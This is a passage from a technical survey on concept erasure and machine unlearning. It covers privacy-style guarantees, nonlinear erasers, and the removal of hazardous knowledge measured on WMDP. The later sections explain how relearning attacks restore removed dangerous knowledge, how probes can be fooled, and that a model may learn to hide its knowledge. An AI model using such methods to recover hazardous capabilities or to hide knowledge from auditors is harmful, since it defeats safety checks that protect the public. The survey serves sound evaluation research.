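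Pufferfish and attribute privacy therefore define the right kind of goal for an eraser. But proving that X′ meets it requires a trustworthy description of how X and Z are related, and nobody has one for a language model's representations.

### Deletion guarantees still concern records

Other researchers have adapted differential privacy to unlearning. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) compare the model after a deletion with a model trained without the deleted record. For every set S of possible models, they require

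e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[model after deletion ∈ S] / Pr[model trained without the record ∈ S] ≤ e^ε

Full retraining satisfies this with ε = 0. For linear classifiers, the paper's method needs less computation than retraining. It makes one correction to the weights to cancel the record's influence, and random noise added to the training objective hides the small error that remains.

A developer who meets this standard can say that the model is almost indistinguishable from one that never saw the record. The standard doesn't cover attackers who also have the old model, which is why they could recover deleted texts even after exact retraining, where ε is zero.

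The guarantee doesn't remove a subject either. If 1,000 documents state a fact and a developer deletes one, the comparison model still learns the fact from the other 999. The developer could request the deletion of all 1,000 together, but would first have to find them. Even then, the guarantee would only show that the model resembles one trained on the remaining documents, which might still be able to infer the fact.

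### Bounding what a set of answers reveals

Someone can sometimes answer a forbidden question by asking a language model several permitted questions and combining the answers. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes *information censorship*, a limit on what a whole set of answers reveals.

The definition starts with a forbidden question and a list A of answers to it that nobody should learn. Let p(a) be the attacker's belief in an answer a beforehand, and p(a | h) the belief after an exchange h with the model. The leakage is

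Σ p(a | h) · log₂[p(a | h) / p(a)], added up over the answers a in A

If a question has one forbidden answer and the attacker's belief in it rises from 25% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log₂ 3.6, or about 1.66 bits. (Any base of logarithm works, and base 2 gives bits.) Multiplying by the final belief gives more weight to leaks that leave the attacker confident. A rise from 10% to 90% leaks 2.85 bits, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% leaks only 0.03, although both beliefs grew ninefold. Becoming confident of an answer that is not on the forbidden list adds no leakage, which is the main difference from mutual information.

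A system provides (k, ε)-information censorship if the expected leakage is at most ε for every set of k questions and every attacker whose prior beliefs belong to a specified collection. Here ε is an amount of information, so its values aren't comparable with values of ε in differential privacy.

Checking every possible set of k questions is infeasible, so Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound that starts from single questions. If no single answer leaks more than ε on average, then

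leakage from k answers ≤ kε + (terms for how the answers depend on one another)

The extra terms vanish if, for example, the forbidden information determines every answer, but they can also account for the entire leak. If one answer reveals W and another reveals the exclusive-or of W and the forbidden bit, kε is zero for an attacker who had no information about W, yet the two answers together leak one full bit. Differential privacy's composition theorem is stronger because its bound is a plain sum with no such terms.

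Glukhov and colleagues also describe a simple way to meet the limit for single questions. The system gives the model's real answer with probability

t = ε / (largest expected leakage from any single question)

or always, if this is more than 1. Otherwise it returns something harmless, such as a blank. If the worst question would leak 1.66 bits and ε is 0.0166, the system answers 1% of the time. The limit applies to an average, so an attacker still gets the complete answer in that 1% of cases. Someone who can ask a hundred times, with a fresh random draw each time, has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. Differential privacy with δ = 0, by contrast, limits what every possible output can reveal, including the unlikely ones.

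If blank answers are useless to honest users, the system keeps only a fraction t of its value. To hold the leakage over a hundred questions to 0.1 bits, even without any extra terms, the operator would have to limit each answer to 0.001 bits. The system would then answer about one question in 1,660. The formula uses the worst question to set the rate for all of them, so the system would answer a question about baking just as rarely unless the operator could prove that it was unrelated.

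A better mechanism might lose less, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every mechanism. An honest user can learn much more than ε bits from an answer only if what they want to know is largely separate from the forbidden knowledge, or if the answer makes attackers more confident of permissible conclusions. Information useful to both honest users and attackers, such as how a pathogen spreads, has to be withheld from everyone.

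Of these definitions, information censorship comes closest to what developers mean when they say a model won't reveal hazardous knowledge. It is also the hardest to verify, because the operator would have to know the most revealing question anyone could ask and everything attackers might already believe. Glukhov and colleagues derive the mechanism and its trade-offs mathematically, but they don't show that a deployed language model can meet the definition.

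## Choosing a stronger guarantee for a representation

Suppose someone wants to share representations of biographies without revealing gender. Differential privacy would hide profession along with gender, and Pufferfish needs a trustworthy description of how X and Z are related. That leaves erasers, which differ mainly in which readers they are meant to stop from recovering gender.

| Readers to stop | Condition on X′ | How to check it |
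|---|---|---|
| Linear predictors | Every class has the same mean | Arithmetic on the fitting data |
| Weighted sums of chosen features, such as squares and products | Every class has the same mean for every feature | Arithmetic on the fitting data |
| Every reader | Every class has the same distribution, so I(X′; Z) = 0 | No finite sample can confirm it |

The second row applies the theorem behind LEACE to a longer list of numbers. This list grows quickly, with 295,296 squares and products for BERT's 768 numbers. An attacker can still switch to features that the eraser ignored, as with the kernel erasers. Only the third condition covers every reader of X′, and even then a reader with side information may be able to recover the concept.

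### How much perfect erasure can keep

Stopping every reader has a price that doesn't depend on the method. If the eraser computes X′ from X without looking up Z, then

I(X′; X) = I(X′; Z) + I(X′; X | Z)

The left side is the information that X′ keeps about X. The first term on the right is the leakage. The second is what X′ reveals about X to someone who already knows Z, and it can't exceed H(X | Z), the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. An eraser that keeps u bits must therefore leak at least

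u − H(X | Z)

bits, and one that leaks nothing can keep at most H(X | Z) bits. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) builds on these bounds, which come from work on the *privacy funnel*, the problem of releasing as much as possible about X while leaking as little as possible about Z.

Suppose X is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 7, and Z is 1 when X is 4 or more. X holds three bits, one of which is Z, so H(X | Z) = 2. A perfect eraser can subtract 4 from every number above 3. The result, X′, is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 in both classes, and it keeps two of the three bits. An eraser that keeps 2.5 bits of X must leak at least 0.5 bits about Z. It can reach that minimum by outputting X′ and also revealing Z for a random half of the inputs.

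Blanking inputs at random sets the upper edge of the privacy funnel. An eraser that releases X unedited five times out of six and a blank otherwise also keeps 2.5 bits, but it leaks 5/6 of a bit, or about 0.83. Keeping u bits this way leaks u · I(X; Z) / H(X) bits, and any eraser that leaks more for the same u is worse than random blanking.

Counting the bits that survive erasure doesn't show whether they are useful. For example, suppose a dataset has four equally common kinds of biography: female surgeons, male surgeons, female nurses and male nurses. One eraser maps surgeons to A and nurses to B. Another maps female surgeons and male nurses to A, and everyone else to B. Both outputs are independent of gender, and both keep one bit, the most that perfect erasure allows. The first output reveals the profession exactly, while the second reveals nothing about the profession and lets anyone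 who already knows it work out the gender.

### Perfect erasure functions

Chowdhury and colleagues construct erasers that meet the limit. They assume that X has finitely many possible values, that each value occurs with only one value of Z, and that each value's probability is known. If the classes have the same probabilities, in any order, the eraser matches values of equal probability across classes and maps each matched set to one output. Subtracting 4 in the example above does this. Every class then has the same output distribution, so the leakage is zero, and someone who knows Z can reverse the matching and recover X.

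When the probabilities differ between classes, the eraser has to randomise. It picks a common output distribution and spreads each class's values over it, losing as little information as possible. Finding the best way to spread them is computationally hard, but a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits. The paper states that the limit of H(X | Z) bits is then out of reach. This is true if each value must always go to the same output, but a randomised eraser with enough outputs can reach the limit, as in this example:

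| Z | Value of X | Probability within the class | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ | 1/2 | Always a |
| 0 | x₂ | 1/2 | b or c, equally often |
| 1 | x₃ | 3/4 | a two thirds of the time, otherwise b |
| 1 | x₄ | 1/4 | Always c |

Both classes produce the outputs a, b and c with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the output is independent of Z. Anyone who knows Z can still identify X from the output. If the classes are equally common, the output X′ keeps all of the roughly 0.91 bits in H(X | Z), compared with 0.66 bits if the eraser uses only two equally likely outputs.

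Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method on simulated points in three dimensions, where they could compute the limits. When the two classes had matching probabilities, the method reached the limit with no measurable leakage. LEACE kept much of X but leaked heavily, and two nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, removed the concept but lost much of the other information. Their method also leaked less than the other methods when it erased gender from GloVe word representations and religion from representations of online comments. The paper plots these comparisons but doesn't give numerical values for LEACE.

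The proof of zero leakage applies best to something like GloVe, where a fixed vocabulary gives a finite list of representations. But almost every new biography produces a representation that has never occurred before. For real data, the experimenters had to estimate the probabilities from samples, and the proof does not cover errors in those estimates.

### Density matching

Practical nonlinear erasers don't need a complete table of probabilities. They train on samples and minimise a computable measure of how much X′ depends on Z. Saillenfest and Lemberger use one of the simplest edits, an orthogonal projection, and choose which dimensions to keep by comparing the classes after the edit. The stronger version of their method, which they call LEOPARD, works as follows:

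1. Delete the linear signal with a version of LEACE that uses an orthogonal projection.
2. Choose a number r of dimensions to keep, and start with an arbitrary set of r perpendicular directions.
3. Project the data onto those directions and measure how far apart the class distributions are.
4. Rotate the directions slightly to reduce that distance, and repeat.

The distance in the third step is the *maximum mean discrepancy*. For two classes, its square is

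(average similarity within class 0) + (average similarity within class 1) − 2 × (average similarity between the classes)

where the similarity of two points x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the classes have the same distribution, a point is on average as similar to the other class as to its own, and the total is zero. With this choice of similarity the converse also holds, so a discrepancy of exactly zero for the full distributions would mean perfect erasure.

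When the method kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, a small neural network predicted gender in the web biographies with 82.1% accuracy without the first step and 55.9% with it. Chance accuracy is 53.5%.

The improvement over LEACE is large on all three of the paper's datasets. The second is a set of GloVe vectors for words with male or female associations, where chance accuracy is 50%. The network still classified 96.3% of them correctly after LEACE, but only 51.8% after density matching with 125 of 300 dimensions kept. The correlation with human ratings of word similarity was 0.64 after density matching, compared with 0.69 after LEACE. The third dataset has tweets labelled by sentiment and by dialect, which is a stand-in for race. LEACE left dialect accuracy at 84.5% and sentiment accuracy at 75.7%. Density matching reduced dialect accuracy to 57.2%, but it had to discard all but 15 of 300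 dimensions to do so, and sentiment accuracy fell to 70.2%.

A projection can only delete whole directions, so removing a concept that is spread over many of them also removes a lot of other information. However, X′ stays in the original space and the user can adjust r. Saillenfest and Lemberger prove a formula for how far the trained edit is from an exact projection, but they don't prove any limit on what an attacker can recover.

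### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues allow the eraser to be nonlinear. Their method, Obliviator, relies on the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of X′ and functions of Z over a complete set of function pairs. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if X′ and Z are independent.

Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. Train a small neural network to lower the HSIC between its output and Z. To preserve other information, the training also rewards a high HSIC between the output and X, between the output and the network's own input, and, when labels are available, between the output and the task W.
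2. Among smooth functions of the output that have no covariance with Z, find those that covary most with the information worth keeping. The values of these functions become the input for the next round.

The earlier kernel methods protected one fixed set of features against linear predictors. Obliviator looks for an output that stays safe even after the attacker applies a further nonlinear function. This problem is harder and has no known formula for its solution. Working in rounds helps, since a single network trained on the same goal reduced the leakage at first but levelled off while an attacker could still do better than chance.

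The experiments used the biographies and two sets of tweets. The attackers were a neural network trained three times and a Gaussian-kernel classifier with seven settings. Obliviator brought even the best attacker's accuracy close to chance on all three datasets, while the best earlier method left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance in the main comparisons. The experiments did not test LEACE.

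Obliviator also removed less task information from newer language models' representations than from BERT's. Akbari and colleagues infer that some of the apparent conflict between profession and gender comes from how a particular model stores them. But part of the conflict is in the data, and no eraser can avoid it. In one experiment, they varied the share of happy tweets in African-American English and measured sentiment accuracy at the point where an attacker could predict dialect 55% of the time. Sentiment accuracy was 74.5% when half of the happy tweets were in that dialect, and 57.8% when 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were.

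Even perfect erasure would have reduced accuracy in the second case. If X′ is independent of dialect, a classifier must label the same share q of each dialect's tweets as happy. If the dialects are equally common and the true shares are 80% and 20%, its accuracy is at most 1 − |0.8 − q| for one dialect and 1 − |0.2 − q| for the other, so its overall accuracy is at most 70%.

### Reconstruction plus independence

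The method that Simai and colleagues published in October 2026 is simpler. An encoder network turns X into a list of 512 numbers, X′. A decoder network receives X′ together with the true value of Z and tries to reproduce X. Training minimises

(mean squared error of the reconstruction) + λ · HSIC(X′, Z)

where λ sets the weight on erasure. Because the decoder gets Z separately, the encoder doesn't need to store it in X′, but it does need to store everything else. The method therefore needs no labels for W. Since X′ is a new list of numbers, though, the recipient has to train new classifiers for it. Decoding everyone's X′ with the same value of Z would return it to the original format, at the cost of some reconstruction error.

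If the decoder reproduces X exactly from X′ and Z, no uncertainty about X remains once both are known, so I(X′; X | Z) equals H(X | Z), its largest possible value. If X′ is also independent of Z, the leakage is zero and X′ keeps as much information about X as any perfect eraser can. Simai and colleagues prove this for discrete data, assuming that X is built from Z and a hidden remainder U that is independent of Z.

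Profession is not independent of gender, so this assumption is unrealistic for the biographies. In a simulation, the experimenters made Z depend increasingly on one of three hidden numbers. A neural probe for Z stayed at chance throughout. The hidden number tied to Z gradually became harder to recover, while the other two remained almost fully recoverable.

### Comparing the results

The table shows what neural networks could predict from BERT's representations of the biographies. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured the first five rows. The last three come from Simai and colleagues, who used a larger attacking network with five hidden layers, so small differences between the two groups of rows mean little.

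| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| Density matching, 350 dimensions kept | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
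| Reconstruction plus independence | about 56% | about 74% |

Against these attackers, LEACE does almost nothing to hide gender, while the newest method hides most of it and lowers profession accuracy by about six points. The newest method also did better than Obliviator on three other language models. With representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, it kept 76.3% profession accuracy when gender accuracy was about 57%, compared with 50% to 70% for Obliviator. With Llama's, profession accuracy was about 81%, but the attacker still predicted gender correctly 63% of the time, well above chance. Simai and colleagues trained every method with five random seeds and reported the best one, which is fair between methods but makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

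None of the rows shows perfect erasure. The biographies' test set has about 100,000 entries, so the sampling error is around 0.16 percentage points, and an accuracy of 55.9% is clearly above 53.5%. By a standard inequality, this implies an average leak of at least 0.006 bits.

### From the ideal optimum to a trained network

The theorem about reconstruction and independence assumes independence. It proves that an eraser achieving both goals would be the best possible one, but it doesn't prove that training achieves them. Simai and colleagues acknowledge this and add a result for imperfect training. If the decoder's error is small, and small errors in X correspond to small errors in U, then X′ and Z together determine U almost exactly. This guarantee concerns usefulness, and the paper has no matching theorem that limits leakage when HSIC is small but not zero.

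Such a theorem would need further assumptions, because HSIC gives little weight to functions that change rapidly. Suppose X′ is a random number between 0 and 1, and Z indicates whether its sixth decimal digit is odd. X′ determines Z, but any smooth function of X′ has at most a tiny covariance with Z, so the HSIC is practically zero. Akbari and colleagues assume that any dependence is smooth, and they describe a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem. Maximum mean discrepancy has the same limitation.

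A failed attack can't close this gap. When Akbari and colleagues tried to erase gender with a single deep network, their neural probes scored at chance, which would normally count as successful erasure. But a Gaussian-kernel classifier reached about 80% on the same representations, and after they compressed the representations to fewer dimensions, the neural probes did about as well as the kernel classifier. The original representations still contained gender information, but in a form that was hard for those networks to learn.

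Simai and colleagues trained probes on the internal states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B to detect whether a prompt was toxic. One of the edits they tested, MiMiC, shifts and stretches the states of toxic text so that their mean and covariance match those of non-toxic text. Anyone who knows the formula can undo this edit, so it can't remove any information.

| States that the probe received | Accuracy in detecting toxicity |
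|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.8% |
| After MiMiC | 71.3% |
| After MiMiC, with the edit undone | 84.9% |
| After reconstruction plus independence, decoded as non-toxic | 77.1% |

If an auditor had tested only the second row, MiMiC would have looked like the best eraser in the table. Simai and colleagues' method can't be undone this way, because it compresses the states to 512 numbers. An attacker could still recover the concept much more often than chance, though one who knew only a prompt's topic would have been right 71.4% of the time.

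### Could a network hide a concept by encrypting it?

The extreme version of this problem is the encrypted concept that Belrose and colleagues described, which no feasible probe can decode without the key. If the encrypted message also contains something useful, an eraser would in general have to decrypt it to remove Z and keep the rest. Someone who knew which numbers stored the message could delete all of it, but would lose the useful part too. Belrose and colleagues' conjecture that nonlinear erasure is intractable in general rests on cases like this.

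The argument rules out a method that works for every X without doing unnecessary damage. It doesn't show that gender in BERT is hard to erase, and the results above suggest that a good deal of erasure is possible on ordinary data. The October 2026 theorem doesn't refute the conjecture, because it assumes X arose in a particular way and doesn't address how hard it is to find the ideal encoder.

An encrypted concept would also be useless to an attacker without the key, so a custodian might consider it safe enough. But someone could obtain the key later. If the network uses the concept, its later layers must be able to decode it, so anyone who holds the weights has the key. An eraser would also miss an encoding that nobody designed, if it is hard for the auditor's probes to learn but easy for the next layer to decode.

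### Restricting access when no eraser is good enough

If the remaining leakage is unacceptable, the custodian can keep X′ private and release only what the recipient needs. For example, a recruiter who wants to know whether each applicant is a surgeon can get a yes-or-no answer from a classifier the custodian runs. By the data-processing inequality, the answer can't reveal more about gender than the classifier's input does, and it usually reveals far less.

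A small output is also much easier to audit. For a yes-or-no answer, the custodian only has to count how often each gender gets a yes. Suppose 34% of men and 30% of women do, and the two are equally common. Then, up to sampling error, the best guess about gender from one answer is right 52% of the time. This limit holds for every attack method, which no audit of a 768-number representation can guarantee. The custodian has to repeat the count for each type of answer and for combinations of answers. If the recipient is likely to know other facts about the applicants, the custodian should also count within groups that share those facts.

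Some recipients need the representations to train their own classifiers. They can send their training code to the custodian and get back only the predictions, or only differentially private totals. Limiting the number of requests reduces how much anyone can reconstruct, and keeping a log may help the custodian identify who is trying. These measures work because recipients who could have trained any probe on X′ themselves can now only submit requests to the custodian.

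The concept is still in the stored representations, so the protection lasts only as long as the access controls do. Anyone with a leaked copy has unlimited time to try every kind of reader on it, including ones that don't exist yet. Combining the two approaches limits that damage, because the leaked copy then contains X′ instead of X. Neither approach helps if the recipient already has the original biographies.

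## Checking a language model whose hazardous knowledge was removed after training

The earlier sections were about hiding a label, such as gender, that someone might read from a list of numbers. With hazardous knowledge, developers worry that a language model can write correct, detailed answers about a dangerous subject, and a guarantee about labels doesn't cover that ability.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and at some layer computes X = (s, a). The first number, s, is 1 for questions on a dangerous subject and −1 for all others. The second, a, is 1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no, and both answers are equally common in each subject. To erase the label "dangerous", LEACE sets s to its average and leaves a unchanged. The erasure is perfect, because no classifier of any kind can tell from the edited vector X′ whether a question was dangerous. But the later layers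 still receive a, so the model answers dangerous questions as well as before. The edit could also make the model less safe, because the probes that developers use to detect dangerous requests rely on a signal like s.

Choosing a different label doesn't solve the problem. Guardedness compares inputs with different values of Z, whereas a fact has the same value for every input. The founding year of the World Health Organization is 1948, whatever prompt the model receives. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, get around this by imagining that the fact had been different. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the founding year is 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the model's weights after training and U(θ) the weights after removal. The removal is complete if

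I(U(θ); Y) = 0

so that nobody could work out the answer from the edited weights. Nobody can measure this directly, since that would mean training the model again in a world with different facts.

No published study appears to have tried LEACE, or erasure at every layer, on hazardous knowledge. The concept scrubbing experiments in *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) noted in *The WMDP Benchmark* that nobody had shown that methods for erasing broad concepts such as gender could eliminate dangerous scientific knowledge. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses LEACE to study language model safety, but it erases information about whether a text is political.

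*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes an edit, related to erasure, that pushes a model's internal states away from a dangerous subject while the model runs. On a test of cybersecurity knowledge, it lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's general knowledge score fell by less than one point. But the edit doesn't change the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without it.

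### The WMDP benchmark

That cybersecurity test is part of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which most research on removing hazardous knowledge uses. The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions, and the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) lists 1,273 questions on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. Each question has four options.

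A public test made of dangerous facts would spread them, so the question writers chose facts that lead up to dangerous knowledge, resemble it or form a small part of it. The developers dropped questions that outside experts flagged as too sensitive. They kept 122 of the dropped biosecurity questions as a private set, to check whether a removal method also affects more sensitive knowledge.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The first inference assumes that the model answers as well as it can, which isn't true of a model that has learned to hide its knowledge.

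### How RMU and ELM work

Two removal methods from 2024 still serve as standard comparisons. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, scrambles the model's internal states when it reads dangerous text. Let h(x) be the states at a chosen layer for a text x. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

- on dangerous text, ‖h_new(x) − c·u‖², where u is a random direction and c a large number
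- on harmless text, α‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖², where α sets how strongly to preserve the original states.

Later layers then receive meaningless input whenever the subject is dangerous. An early version of the method used a different target, which was the original state shifted from "expert" toward "novice". It changed the weights of only three layers, so any facts in the other layers remained.

*Erasure of Language Memory* (ELM), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, works on the model's output probabilities. It asks the original model how likely each next token would be if a novice had written the text, and how likely if an expert had. The edited model learns to match

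new probability ∝ p × (p_novice / p_expert)^η

where p is the original probability and η sets the strength. Suppose η = 1 and two tokens each have p = 0.2. If the first has a probability of 0.1 for a novice and 0.4 for an expert, its new weight is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the second is equally likely for both, it keeps its weight of 0.2. The token that only an expert would write is now four times less likely than the other. Further training terms keep the model's behaviour on harmless text unchanged and its writing fluent.

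The table gives scores that Gandikota and colleagues measured. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Version | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% |
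| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 82.7% | 61.8% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ELM | 33.1% | 27.1% | 78.4% |

Both methods lower Zephyr's scores on the dangerous subjects almost to the level of guessing, and reduce its general knowledge only slightly on average. The loss is larger in neighbouring subjects. When Li and colleagues tested the early version of their method on Zephyr, scores on college biology and computer science held up, but scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply.

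These scores measure the model's answers, so Li and colleagues also examined its internal activations. They trained linear probes at every layer on half of the questions, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing on the other half. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the method does more than hide the information superficially. Deeb and Roger object that a linear probe is too weak to detect information in the weights. It reads what the model computes for a prompt, which RMU scrambles, and the facts may still be in the weights.

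### Relearning and its control

A stronger test is *relearning*, in which an auditor trains the edited model further and checks whether the knowledge returns. This training may itself teach the model the subject, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the removal failed. The proper control is a model that never had the knowledge and receives the same training. If the control ends at 31% and the edited model at 60%, the difference must come from something the removal left behind.

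Deeb and Roger designed their test to keep new learning to a minimum:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Remove all of them from the model.
3. Retrain the edited model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions).
4. Test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions).

Retraining the model on other facts can't restore the held-out facts if they are gone. But if the removal only trained the model to avoid giving such answers, the retraining can undo that for all of the facts at once.

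They applied three removal methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, training in reverse on the unwanted facts, and training on wrong answers. They limited the strength of each method so that scores on other material fell by at most 5%. Their *recovery rate* is the edited model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts the model learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. One of the datasets was a version of WMDP without skill-based questions or near-duplicates.

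The recovery rate somewhat overstates the failure, because a model can also earn points by guessing. If the original model scores 64%, a model that has lost all the tested knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 25/64, or 39%. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 56%, so the model still has 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

For a fourth dataset, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and first had to teach these to the model. This let them use a model that had never been taught the birth years as a control. After retraining, it scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, so the retraining revealed very little about them. They also built a model that certainly still contained the facts. They taught it the birth years while changing only the first half of its layers, then trained it to withhold them while changing only the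 second half. It scored 35% before retraining and 83% afterwards. At least in this case, the test can therefore distinguish a model that lacks the facts from one trained to withhold them.

Two of the three removal methods did much better on the birthdays. The recovery rate was below 35%, close to guessing, after training in reverse or training on wrong answers, but it stayed high after RMU. Facts learned in a short round of later training may be easier to remove than facts from a model's original training. Researchers who test removal methods on invented facts could therefore overestimate how well those methods work on real hazardous knowledge. The result also depends on details of the data. An earlier version of the dataset accidentally gave some names more than one birthday, and with that version the retraining did recover the facts.

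Even this test can't prove that knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practising part of a skill teaches some of the rest. To check for a skill, an auditor needs a comparison model that never learned it, such as one trained on filtered data.

### How quickly the knowledge returns

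Relearning tests from 2026 mostly agree with Deeb and Roger. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct of several well-known removal methods, including some that their inventors had presented as robust. The experimenters trained the models on 1,020 biosecurity questions and scored them on 255 others. None of the methods prevented relearning once the experimenters had tried enough learning rates.

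In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) measured how quickly the removed knowledge could be recovered. They trained edited versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 100 WMDP biosecurity questions. The original model scored 64.8%.

| Removal method | Before relearning | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
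| Training in reverse | 38.9% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| Training in reverse, with normal training on other text | 40.7% | 49.8% | 58.2% | 62.1% | 64.1% |
| Editing internal states | 42.3% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 51.2% | 58.4% |

After training in reverse removed the hazardous knowledge, the model regained 85% of it within 25 steps. With LOCUS, Das and Roy's own method, the model regained 25% after 25 steps and 76% after 100. LOCUS also preserved 95.8% of the model's general abilities, compared with 87.4% for training in reverse.

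LOCUS is the closest that any of these methods comes to linear erasure. Das and Roy pair each dangerous question with a harmless one that has the same topic and format. By swapping internal states between the two, they find which parts of the model matter most for the dangerous answers. They then collect the main directions in which the paired states differ, leave out what overlaps with directions that harmless tasks use, and change the weights W of those parts to

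W(I − λQQᵀ)

where the columns of Q are the remaining directions. With λ = 1, this has the same effect as deleting those directions from the input with an orthogonal projection. A round of training in reverse follows. One direction was far from enough. Average accuracy over the three WMDP subjects was 62.1% originally, about 52% when the method used one direction, and 41% when it used eight.

Das and Roy also trained linear probes to find the right answers in the model's internal states. The probes scored over 76% before removal. They still scored about 67% after the model was trained in reverse, but after LOCUS they scored only 31.5% in the middle layers. An auditor who relied on linear probes would have concluded that LOCUS had removed nearly everything, yet 100 training steps brought the model's own score back to 58.4%.

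The comparison doesn't include a model that never knew the subject, so some of each gain may be new learning from the 100 questions. All four versions trained on the same questions, but the LOCUS version gained much less in the first 25 steps. This could be because LOCUS removed more of the knowledge or because it made the model slower to learn about biosecurity from any source, and either would look the same in the table.

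A rise in the hazardous-knowledge score after relearning can mislead an auditor if the removal method damaged the model so badly that relearning mostly repaired it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports such a case with Zephyr. Training in reverse had reduced the model's general accuracy to 26.3%, and relearning raised it to 54.5%. The hazardous-knowledge score also rose, by 16.5 points, but the paper attributes that to the repair of a collapsed model. An auditor should therefore track scores on harmless subjects as well.

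Ranking methods by how many points return after relearning can also mislead, because a method that removed little can look robust when few points return. *TRIAGE* found that on several models, the most points returned for the methods with the best scores before relearning. To avoid this problem, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods at almost identical starting scores. Its proposed addition to an existing method still lowered the score after relearning, so different starting points don't explain the improvement.

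### Why it comes back

Fine-tuning can change a model's output long before it changes the model's internal representations. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then continued training on sentences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their output. But they could still interpret those rules in their input, and the representations behind this ability began to fade only after many times more training. Halving the learning rate doubled the time until the behaviour was suppressed but quadrupled the time until the representations faded. The same kind of gap appeared in a model trained on two languages and then on only one of them. Luo and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, not RMU or ELM, but developers who stop training as soon as the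 dangerous answers disappear may be stopping much too early.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, looked at how weights move during recovery. They used two-layer networks that check whether an input satisfies a logical formula, such as "(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)". Each bracket stands for a concept, and a person can see in the weights where the network has stored it. The experimenters erased one bracket, retrained the network and compared two movements, the change in the weights during erasure and the change during recovery. They calculated what share of the second movement lay along the line of the first:

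‖part of the recovery parallel to the erasure‖ / ‖whole recovery‖

A move in a random direction would give a ratio of about 0.42 on average for a bracket with four variables. The measured averages were between 0.91 and 1.00, even when the retraining used only other brackets. The ratio doesn't distinguish moving back from moving further away, but most of the networks detected the erased bracket again, so they had evidently moved back.

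The same experiment includes something close to a control that never had the erased knowledge. In one version, a new network learned from the old one using only permitted data, so it had no earlier weights to return to. When the retraining data included only the erased bracket, these new networks needed a median of 17 passes to detect it, compared with 7 for networks that had been trained in reverse. When the data included only other brackets, none of the new networks detected the erased one within 60 passes, while 46% of those trained in reverse did. It is unknown whether large language models return so exactly to their earlier weights.

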